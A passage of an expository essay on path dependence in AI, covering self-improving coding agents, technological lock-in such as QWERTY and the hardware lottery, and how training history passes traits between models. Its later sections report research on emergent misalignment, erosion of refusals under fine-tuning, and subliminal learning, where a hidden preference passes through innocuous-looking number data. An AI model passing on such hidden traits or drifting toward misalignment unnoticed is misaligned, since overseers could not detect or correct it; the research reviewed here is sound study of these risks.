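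Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the rule. Count all the tasks that members of the clade have solved (S) and failed (F). For each agent, draw a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F)),

and let the agent with the highest draw produce the next child. The draws centre on the clade's success rate and vary less as results accumulate, so an agent with few results still gets an occasional chance. The constant κ controls how much the draws vary.

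For example, suppose agent A solved 12 of its 20 tasks and each of its three children solved 8 of 20. Agent B solved 10 of 20, and each of its three children solved 14 of 20. A has the higher score, but its clade solved 36 of 80 tasks and B's solved 52 of 80, so with κ = 1 the rule selects B more than 99% of the time.

Like Harris's lineage exponent, this measure scores an agent by its descendants, but it can count only those that already exist. A lineage that must get worse for several generations before it improves will score poorly until then and receive few further attempts.

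Liu, Liu and colleagues kept Huxley's search rule in their system, Mendel, but changed the evidence that agents see when they edit themselves. A Huxley agent studies one failed task at a time. A Mendel agent can also compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. In the second case, it works out what the other agent did differently and adapts the idea to its own program rather than copying the code.

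Comparing failed tasks should help an agent find the fault they share. In a simple model, a program has many parts, and a task succeeds only if all the parts it needs work. Suppose a failed task needs four parts and one is faulty. An agent that picks one of the four at random to repair has a 25% chance of choosing correctly. If a second task failed because of the same fault and needs only two of those four parts, the agent can choose between those two, which raises its chance to 50%.

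Huxley and Mendel started from the same agent and the same small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each had a budget of 200 task attempts. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, Huxley raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% and Mendel to 78.3%. On Polyglot, Huxley raised it from 50.8% to 77.9% and Mendel to 93.2%. Without comparisons between lineages, Mendel reached only 74.6% on Polyglot. Borrowing between lineages seems to help them find improvements they would otherwise have missed, which should make them less dependent on their own past. But the evidence is thin, because the difference on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks out of 60 and the researchers could afford few repeat runs.

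The Mendel experiments provide little evidence about local optima. In the theoretical model, repairing a faulty part never does harm, so the landscape has a single peak and no search can get trapped. Liu, Liu and colleagues use "history-dependent" to mean that their system can't make useful comparisons until its archive contains enough failures and enough tasks attempted by several lineages.

### Agents that edit the improvement procedure

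The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses what to improve through a fixed step that people designed for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step editable. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The archive works as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The researchers ran each method five times. On Polyglot, the hyperagents' median score rose from 14% to 34%, about the same as for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their advantage appeared on other kinds of task. When predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, they reached a median of 71%, compared with 59% for a Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand, though the difference was not statistically significant. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came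 from learning to format them correctly.

Without an archive, the hyperagents' median score on this task stayed at zero. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 56%, so at least three of the five runs scored zero while at least one did quite well. Chance evidently made a large difference. But the obstacle may have been something as simple as the answer format, and a longer run might have overcome it.

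In one experiment, agents had to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. They practised on rewards for walking forward, and were then tested on writing a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often produced agents whose robots learned to stand tall, while the hyperagents' robots almost always learned to jump, which takes the body higher. The robots that stood tall were stuck at a local optimum of behaviour, but this doesn't show that the lineage of agents was stuck too, because a single edit to the agent might have been enough to produce a better reward function.

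Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran something close to a historical difference experiment. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, stopped them from changing, and used them to build agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the best of these agents had a median accuracy of 63%, while the original meta agent produced nothing that worked. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 62%, and transferring only the task agent gave 10%. The lineage's past had therefore greatly changed its ability to improve.

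That advantage almost disappeared when the meta agents could keep evolving. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading, lineages with experience of the other tasks reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The less experienced lineages seem to have caught up, as unfit bacteria often do. However, five runs per group can't rule out a moderate lasting difference. The lineages also differed only in experience, since all descended from the same original program.

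In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a third editable part, a predictor of how a child will do on each task before it is tested. If the predicted score is below the parent's actual score, the meta agent can revise its edit once. The child is then tested regardless of the prediction. Every five generations, the meta agent proposes a new predictor, which replaces the old one only if it better predicts the results of the next five children.

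Over five runs of 40 generations on Polyglot, the median of the best score so far, averaged over each run, was 0.306 with the predictor and 0.210 for ordinary hyperagents. Much of that advantage came from extra computation. When both methods had the same budget of tokens (the units of text that models process), the predictor's lead shrank to 10.9%. On 166 tasks that the search had never used, the final agents from runs with the predictor scored 13.25 percentage points higher than the starting agent, compared with a gain of 5.42 points for ordinary hyperagents.

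Prediction could make a search more efficient but also more short-sighted. Under the rule, an edit is sent back for revision whenever it seems likely to lower the score, yet the Darwin Gödel Machine made such edits on the way to its best agent. Xie and colleagues suggest that a future predictor might identify early edits that lead to improvements several generations later.

### Nine runs that ended close together

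The best evidence on how much repeated runs differ comes from ELITE, a system that doesn't use test scores, described in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026). In ELITE, the current agent proposes seven improvements and builds each one as a separate child. A model then reads the children's code, decides which changes are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes basic checks, such as whether it runs and uses its tools correctly, and ELITE keeps no archive.

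Ren and colleagues ran ELITE, Darwin and Huxley three times each with the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Darwin and Huxley selected agents by their scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. None of the three systems used the other two benchmarks until its search was over.

| System | SWE-bench Pro (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
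| Darwin, three runs | 86.7, 85.0, 88.3 | 64.0, 64.0, 62.0 | 62.0, 62.0, 64.0 |
| Huxley, three runs | 86.7, 88.3, 90.0 | 68.0, 62.0, 66.0 | 64.0, 64.0, 66.0 |
| ELITE, three runs | 86.7, 85.0, 85.0 | 72.0, 74.0, 74.0 | 68.0, 68.0, 72.0 |

On SWE-bench Pro, all nine runs finished within three tasks of one another. If many poor local optima trapped searches here, some runs should have ended well below the rest, especially ELITE's, which had no earlier agents to return to. In the ELITE run that the researchers examined most closely, the score fell twice but finished at 86.7%.

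The systems differed more on the two benchmarks that weren't used for selection. ELITE's agents improved on both, whereas Darwin's did no better than the starting agent on either. Similarly, Lenski's populations of bacteria performed alike on glucose but differed on maltose. But those populations had all evolved under the same conditions, so chance must have caused their differences. Here, runs of the same system mostly resembled each other, and the differences between systems were larger. The abilities that weren't selected for seem to have depended more on how the agents were selected than on chance events during the search.

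A variant of ELITE that kept the highest-scoring of the seven children, instead of combining their changes, supports this reading. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0% on Polyglot. That was a single run, but it suggests that selecting on a benchmark can produce agents that are good at that benchmark and little else. The SWE-bench Pro score also shows that the other runs hadn't reached the highest possible score.

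The first successful update in one ELITE run suggests why the nine runs ended so close together. The starting agent solved 60% of the tasks. Six of its seven children, each with a different change, solved between 76.7% and 83.3%, while the seventh was badly broken and solved 3.3%. The agent that combined compatible changes solved 81.7%. Added together, the six gains would have taken the score past 100%, so the changes must have overlapped or had diminishing returns. When many different first steps lead to nearly the same score, the choice of first step has little effect on capability.

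All nine runs began with the same program, so they are parallel replays and can't show whether a different start would have led to a different outcome. Ren and colleagues also tried ELITE on another starting program, mini-swe-agent, whose score rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. But they switched to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, at the same time, so we can't separate the effect of the starting program from that of the model.

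### Peaks, noise or weak models?

Strictly speaking, none of these experiments can show that an agent has reached a local optimum, because an agent that can write any code has a practically unlimited number of changes to try. A search that stalls after 80 attempts may simply have missed the good ones. What people choose to hold fixed also limits what it can find:

| System | What the agents can change | What stays fixed |
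|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Their own tools, prompts and routines | Model, diagnosis step, rule for choosing parents, benchmark |
| Huxley | The same | Model, search rule, benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the improvement procedure | Model, tasks, scoring, rule for choosing parents |
| Mendel | Their own tools, prompts and routines | Model, search rule, types of comparison, benchmark |
| ELITE | The same | Model, procedure for combining changes, basic checks |
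| Hyperagents with a predictor | Task agent, meta agent and predictor | Model, tasks, scoring, rules for choosing parents and requesting revisions |

The fixed model probably explains a good deal of the stalling. After the main Darwin run, Zhang, Hu and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both the starting scaffold and the best evolved one. The newer model scored 19.0% in the starting scaffold, one point less than the old model, but 59.5% in the evolved scaffold, 9.5 points more. In the notation used earlier for two changes,

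ε = 59.5 − 50.0 − 19.0 + 20.0 = 10.5 points.

A scaffold that can't be improved with one model may have plenty of room for improvement with the next, so a new model can free a lineage that had seemed stuck. Better models can also make much of the earlier search unnecessary. With a 2026 model, the unimproved agent in the Mendel experiments scored 68.3% on its SWE-bench Verified tasks, while Darwin reached 50.0% on its own selection of tasks after 80 iterations.

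A search can also stall on a plateau, where agents can't detect any path to improvement from their starting point. In Zhou's (2026) *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, agents built on a fixed model rewrote their scaffolds to play text-based games. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI and 33.0 in Crafter, but not at all in the NetHack Learning Environment, the hardest game. Zhou attributes this to a model too weak for the game and to feedback that did little to show which changes were improvements. A better model or more informative scoring might help in such a case, but restarting from an older version wouldn't.

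Cost has a similar effect. Testing each child takes money and time, so researchers test on few tasks, which makes scores noisy, and stop after a few dozen generations. Lenski's bacteria needed about 31,500 generations to evolve citrate use, and nobody has run a lineage of agents for nearly that long. An archive lets a search undo damage, recover from a misleading score and leave a local optimum, so when an archive helps, we can't tell which of these problems the search had. The best evidence for real local optima is still the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always edited the best agent and finished ten points behind the full version, but it was run only once on each benchmark.

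None of these agents changed how their underlying models were trained, though such a change could improve a lineage much more than a new editing tool could. Agents may not yet be good at inventing such changes. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgement among their current limits, which better training and scaffolds might overcome. Even then, a shortage of computing power or the need for real-world experiments could slow progress. A lineage whose agents lack creativity and judgement could stall because they don't propose good changes, even if it isn't stuck at a local optimum.

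### What the scores leave out

These experiments select agents for solving tasks, or in ELITE's case for running properly, and almost never record the agents' values. Zhang, Hu and colleagues monitored their agents and found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they warn that a benchmark that omits safety could let misalignment grow over successive generations. Liu, Liu and colleagues did no dedicated safety audit of the agents that Mendel produced. So even the close agreement among the nine runs on SWE-bench Pro is no evidence that their agents would behave alike in ways the tests didn't measure.

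One hyperagent's notes on its own lineage describe two agents that reviewed papers with similar accuracy but made different kinds of errors. The agent from generation 55 was right about 63% of papers, and the agent from generation 64 was right about 61%. The earlier agent accepted a quarter of all papers, and the later one accepted just over half. Of the papers the conference had accepted, the earlier agent accepted 38% and the later one 64%. Selection on accuracy would rank the two almost equally, although the later agent accepts many more of both the good papers and the bad ones.

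## Which early design choices become hard to reverse?

A search on a rugged landscape gets stuck because every nearby alternative is worse. But a design can become permanent even when its rivals are just as good, because each use of it makes the next more attractive. Economists call this increasing returns. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which becomes more valuable to each railway as more connecting lines adopt it.

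In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. One side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog runs into the road on the first morning. The remaining drivers then join that side, and soon nobody can safely use the other.

### Balls in an urn

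The standard model is an urn that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected final share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The expected final share always equals the current share, because if r of the n balls are red, the expected share after one more draw is

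(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n.

Later draws matter much less. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, another red ball raises the expected final share of red only from 0.5 to about 0.505.

In this version, neither colour takes over. The share of red settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, vary the strength of the reinforcement by making the chance of drawing a colour with x balls proportional to x^p. The table shows what happens after a red first draw:

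| p | Chance that the second draw is red | Expected final share of red | How the process ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | The colours have equal shares |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Red's share settles at an unpredictable level |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | One colour has nearly all the balls |

In a simple urn model, the urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, and each draw adds a ball of the drawn colour. A colour's chance of being drawn is proportional to its number of balls raised to the power p. With p = 2, the first colour drawn also wins every later draw in about 54% of runs. For any p above 1, one colour wins every draw past some point (Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer, 2004). The first event can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on p, and we can't determine p for a design choice in AI from the model.

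Real adopters have preferences, which can delay lock-in. In Arthur's main model, half the adopters prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose that each gains 5 points from the preferred technology, and that every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Once A leads by 6, even people who prefer B choose A. On average, one technology gains a lead of 6 after 36 adoptions, and everyone then chooses it. By the time A leads by 100, getting someone who prefers B to choose it would take a subsidy of more than 95 points. If each adoption instead made a technology less attractive, for example by using up a scarce material, neither could dominate the market.

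Foresight doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in, and Arthur noted in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that rational expectations about what others will choose can make it worse.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and other inventors were building typewriters without typebars. Some of these had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

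David gives three reasons why QWERTY became hard to replace. A typewriter was useful only to someone who knew its layout, a layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and typists who had learned one layout could not easily switch. David argues that typing therefore standardised on the wrong system. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout reportedly paid for itself within ten days.

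*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that QWERTY was an excellent solution to jamming, which happened when neighbouring typebars moved in quick succession. Typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would use neighbouring typebars in succession only 146 times with the QWERTY arrangement, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak. If that argument is right, the layout was less of an accident than David suggests, and by Beatty's standard less contingent, since another competent inventor might have found something similar. But jamming can't explain why people still use QWERTY on computers.

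The wider dispute is about how often lock-in does avoidable harm. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three cases. An early choice may persist and be as good as any other, it may turn out to be worse in a way nobody could have known at the time, or people may keep it despite knowing that a better option is worth switching to. Only the third is an avoidable inefficiency, and Liebowitz and Margolis consider it hard to demonstrate, partly because people who are losing out have a reason to organise a switch. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes a laboratory study in which people choosing between competing platforms never got stuck on the inferior one in sixty rounds, even when it had a substantial head start.

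These objections are much weaker for values, because equally profitable AI designs can pursue different aims. An unforeseeable mistake also does as much damage as an avoidable one. And people organise a switch only if they notice that something is wrong, which is harder when no test measures the trait.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the ingredients of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s. But these networks depend on multiplying large matrices, which requires many simple operations at once, and the processors of the time worked through instructions one by one. AI students also learned LISP and Prolog, languages that were good for writing logical rules but cumbersome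 for neural networks.

In the 2000s, researchers discovered that graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games and animation, were good at multiplying matrices. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Hooker expected more specialised chips to make unconventional ideas more expensive to pursue. A new chip typically cost $30–80 million, took two to three years to develop, and made commercial sense only if people would use it for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore designed for methods that were already popular. Capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs.

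Much of what has happened since fits this prediction. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) describes how the Transformer architecture, first designed for language, spread to images and audio. One version cuts an image into 196 patches and processes them as a sequence, much like words. Seol attributes the spread to GPUs, and *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the Transformer the "ultimate winner of the GPU era" because it relies heavily on matrix multiplication. Both papers propose rival designs, which creates an incentive to explain the Transformer's success as luck.

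Chipmakers have also adapted their designs to the Transformer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiplied matrices so fast that the exponentials in the Transformer's attention mechanism began to take up a substantial share of the time. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), Nvidia then doubled the speed of key attention instructions in Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia says its Rubin chips speed up exponentials by a factor of two to four, depending on the number format. This is a fairly pure case of increasing returns, since the architecture spread because it suited the chips, and newer chips suit it even better.

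*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that developers could neglect text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) suggests designing chips and algorithms together around the physical properties of circuits.

Still, unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks by about three decades but didn't stop them. Hooker also acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

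### Seven choices in AI

Hardware is one of several early choices that later systems build on. The table covers seven of them, and its last column reflects judgement rather than measurement.

| Choice | What depends on it | Main cost of replacing it | Replaced before? | Likely effect on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | Chips, training code, years of tuning | New training runs, perhaps on unsuitable chips | Yes, Transformers displaced recurrent networks | Small |
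| Chips | Data centres, low-level code, choice of architecture | Years of development and new software | Yes, GPUs displaced ordinary processors | Small |
| Pretraining on human text | Language, general knowledge, all later training | Finding another source of general knowledge | In games such as Go, but not in general-purpose language models | Large |
| Assistant character | Products, training examples, users' habits | Retraining, new safety tests, lost customers | Details often, the basic role rarely | Large |
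| Written specification of behaviour | Training examples and graders based on it | Little for the text, more for retraining | Yes, repeatedly | Large if training follows it closely |
| Benchmarks and graders | Choice of which systems to develop | New tests, loss of comparison with older results | Benchmarks often | Potentially large |
| Code that runs the improvement loop | Experiments, archives, permissions | Rewriting and rechecking | Yes, in research systems | Indirect, through what it keeps |

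The architecture and the chips are expensive to replace, but the benefits of a better one quickly show up in speed or test scores. Some of the work also carries over to the replacement. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), which describes a matrix multiplication method for Ascend chips, explains that the reasoning behind the arithmetic applies to other hardware, while the plan for moving data through memory depends on the particular chip.

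Human text is harder to do without than human game records were in Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and was stronger. Self-play worked because the rules of Go determine who has won, but there are no such rules for judging whether an answer about medicine is wise or a system's aims are good.

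Learning from human text may also shape how AI systems do research. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that science is stuck at a local optimum because human habits of thought, familiar notation and the way institutions reward research favour existing frameworks. An AI trained on scientific papers would start with the same notation and many of the same assumptions. Mabrok's claim that much better frameworks exist is hard to test, since nobody can compare today's science with theories that no one has invented.

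Pretraining on human text is a poor example of historical contingency. Early developers had no obvious practical alternative as a source of general knowledge, so most competent teams would have made the same choice. It also tends to make lineages alike, since nearly all leading language models share it.

The assistant character is a better example of an early design choice that is hard to reverse. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 as a system that continued whatever text a customer gave it, so products without a helpful persona were a real alternative. Once chatbots became popular, companies collected conversations with assistants, built tests for assistants and competed for users who expected one. The web also filled with text by and about assistants, which later models can learn from. Each successful assistant therefore makes it more likely that later systems will be assistants too.

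Specifications are the easiest of the seven to edit. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since publishing it in 2024, and Anthropic replaced its original constitution for Claude with a much longer one in January 2026. But a new document changes little if the training examples and graders still follow the old one.

Public benchmarks become less useful as models master them. GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, had a harder successor within about a year. A company's internal grader can last longer because outsiders don't see its flaws, and replacing it requires an independent way to judge whether the new one is better. The same difficulty applies to changing the improvement loop. Researchers have changed how self-improving agents choose parents, compare failures and accept new versions, but they made those changes from outside the loop. If every proposed change to a loop's rules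 had to be approved under its current rules, the loop could be much harder to correct, as the Gödel machine's fixed goal illustrates.

### Lasting imprints or rapid replacement?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that early choices about training data, alignment procedures and governance are "foundational imprints" that leave lasting traces in later models. The paper's examples include Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive requests and xAI's decision to promote its Grok chatbot as "anti-woke".

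These examples show that developers and governments influence how models behave, but not that the influence would outlast the policy behind it. A Chinese model may refuse a question because the rules still require it to, however earlier models in its lineage behaved. To find an imprint, researchers would have to remove the original cause, let developers retrain the system for another purpose, and see whether the behaviour remained. Even if it did, it might not be entrenched the way some changes in ancient proteins are.

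AI researchers often replace established designs, which counts against strong claims that early choices are permanent. Even railways changed, despite their heavy physical infrastructure. Jedlička recounts that the United States once had more than twenty incompatible track gauges, most of which gave way to a single standard after the Civil War.

Developers mostly replace parts of AI systems to improve speed, cost or test scores, so a trait that bears on a system's values but affects none of these could survive many redesigns. The rapid replacement of architectures and benchmarks is therefore good evidence that current ones won't last, but weaker evidence that the aims of the systems built with them will change. Such a trait might still be easy to change once someone noticed it.

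### Does cheap AI labour make switching easier?

AI systems that write most of a company's code should make some changes much cheaper. Suppose replacing an architecture costs 60 units for programming, 30 for computing and 10 for safety tests. If AI cuts the programming cost by nine-tenths, the total falls from 100 to 46. Even if programming were free, the total would still be 40, because computing and safety tests would cost the same as before.

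Making it easier to convert between standards can also strengthen the existing one. In David's account, typewriter makers in the 1890s could change their keyboards at little cost, but typists could not easily relearn, so the makers of rival machines switched to QWERTY. If AI agents can quickly adapt any new program to the dominant chip, that chip's users have less reason to buy a different one.

AI agents could make a new chip easier to adopt by writing the software it lacks. Hooker lists a lack of shared software among the reasons that early neural-network hardware struggled. Whether an early design choice lasts depends on which part of the system remains hard to change, because the parts that are easier to change tend to adapt to it. AI agents may also work best with programming tools that appear often in their training data, and using those tools would produce more examples of them.

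Most of the effort of replacing the assistant character or the graders may go into finding out whether the replacement is safe. A company that has used one assistant for years knows something about how it behaves in rare situations, but has no such record for a new one. AI can run many more tests than people can, but testing models descended from the old assistant may share the faults the company is trying to remove.

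## How does a model's history shape the values it passes on?

Models descended from the same assistant can share its faults because models pass traits to one another, sometimes without anyone noticing. Some of these traits may have begun as accidents of training. How common such accidents are depends on how much chance and early events affect the outcome of a training run.

### One training run

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) calls training highly path-dependent if small changes to the process can greatly change how the final model behaves, for example in situations that the training didn't cover. In such training, what a model learns first persists and shapes what it learns next. When path dependence is low, later training replaces poor early solutions with better ones, and every run produces a similar model.

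High and low path dependence each have benefits and risks for safety. If path dependence is high, developers can inspect a model's aims halfway through training and expect what they find to hold at the end, and a small early correction may last. But two companies that follow nearly the same recipe may get models with different aims. If path dependence is low, the companies will get similar models, but a safe trait that seemed stable could disappear late in training.

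Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether persistence within a run and variation between runs occur together. Persistence can occur without variation. If every run learned the same things first and kept them, the middle of a run would predict its end very well, but the runs would hardly differ.

One commenter on the post pointed to a small network trained with a penalty on large weights for only its first 100 steps. The network kept a distinctive solution for at least 5,000 more steps. Another commenter didn't count such cases as path dependence, because ordinary runs would almost never take that route. They do count under Desjardins's definition, because an early change alters the outcome.

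A third commenter expected a model's history to matter most where its behaviour affects its later training data. In ordinary pretraining, developers choose the text in advance, so a model's early mistakes don't change what it trains on next. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. One common method, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and rewards the better ones relative to the rest. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that when most of the samples are the same, there is little to compare. Suppose a model gives one answer to a contested question 99% of the time, and the method takes eight samples. All eight will be the same 92% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them. If the model gave each of two answers half the time, this would happen in under 1% of cases. An early leaning can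 therefore survive even if the alternative would earn more reward, because the model rarely tries it.

### The same recipe with different seeds

Researchers can repeat a model's training with a different random seed, which changes the model's initial weights, the order of its training data, or both. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every version scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, a difference that would hardly have affected selection by the standard test.

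All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated pretraining itself, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two unstable runs. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

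κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they actually agree on 62.5%. Larger models may vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models drifted apart early in training and then slowly came back together, while those of smaller models never came back together.

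In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured social bias in the ten 410-million-parameter models by how often each favoured a stereotyped sentence over one with the stereotype reversed. Overall scores on one benchmark differed by at most 3.94 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44. Much of that larger gap may be noise, since van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small or poor benchmarks explain much of the variation in such scores. In a category of 72 questions, the highest and lowest scores among ten models with the same underlying tendency would typically be about 18 points apart if their answers varied independently.

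Later training of bigger models gives similar results. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports three runs that trained a model to answer in a particular style. Stereotyped answers rose in all three, by 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points, though only the largest rise was clearly distinguishable from zero. Results can vary more between runs of reinforcement learning. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested two reward formulas in three runs each and measured how much the models' behaviour depended on their written reasoning. Under one formula, the effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third, and results differed more between runs with the same formula than between the two formulas.

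The most worrying accidents involve emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found this consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. However, chance isn't the whole explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested different learning schedules for one narrow task, and none clearly produced a better-aligned model that had learned the task equally well. In that case, the data and the starting model seem to have mattered more than the training path.

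### Four channels

Once a model has a trait, it can reach the next model through four channels:

| Channel | How an accident survives | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited weights | It stays in the weights unless later training changes it | Training aimed at the trait, or a new model trained from scratch |
| Training data written by the predecessor | The successor imitates it, even where readers can't see it | Data from people or from unrelated models |
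| The predecessor as grader | The grader rewards answers that resemble its own | Human or unrelated graders |
| A human-written specification applied afresh | It returns if the old model supplies the weights, examples or grades | Applying the text without the old model's help |

The first three channels preserve accidents by default. A specification can remove these accidents because it describes what people want rather than what the last model happened to do. Most developers use several channels at once, so an accident that one channel removes can come back through another.

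### What stays in the weights

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) in effect ran a historical difference experiment. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual dataset and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases. In a test of anchoring, for example, a model first considers whether to allocate more than 74% of a budget and then chooses a percentage, which may drift towards 74. After fine-tuning, models with the same pretraining still had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

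Opinions seem easier to overwrite. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models about contested topics at many points during fine-tuning, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training one small Llama model on the WildChat dataset raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on another dataset, Alpaca, raised that probability by one point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15. Most of the change came early. Later preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, rarely altered these stances, mainly because the two answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. The stances did change when the researchers trained models on a dataset they had built so that the two answers expressed clearly different values.

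Weights can also preserve differences that tests of current behaviour don't reveal. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained model and trained each on a different final batch of pretraining text, about 1% the size of the text already used. One batch was ordinary web text, and another was harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe responses. After the same fine-tuning, all six copies scored within about a point of one another on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability.

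The next stage of training, again identical for all copies, lowered the web-text copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0. A developer choosing between these two copies on their test scores would have had no reason to prefer either. The safety text protected refusals only if it came last. The effect also appeared in a second model family and under reinforcement learning, but it almost vanished when the final batch was a tiny fraction of earlier training. The models had about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a leading model is unclear.

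### Preferences hidden in numbers

Text written by a predecessor can pass on its habits quite openly. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral ones. Developers can look for such habits and filter them out. In 2025, however, Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and the basic experiment goes as follows:

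1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

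The student often names owls. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The teacher can also get its trait from fine-tuning instead of an instruction, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

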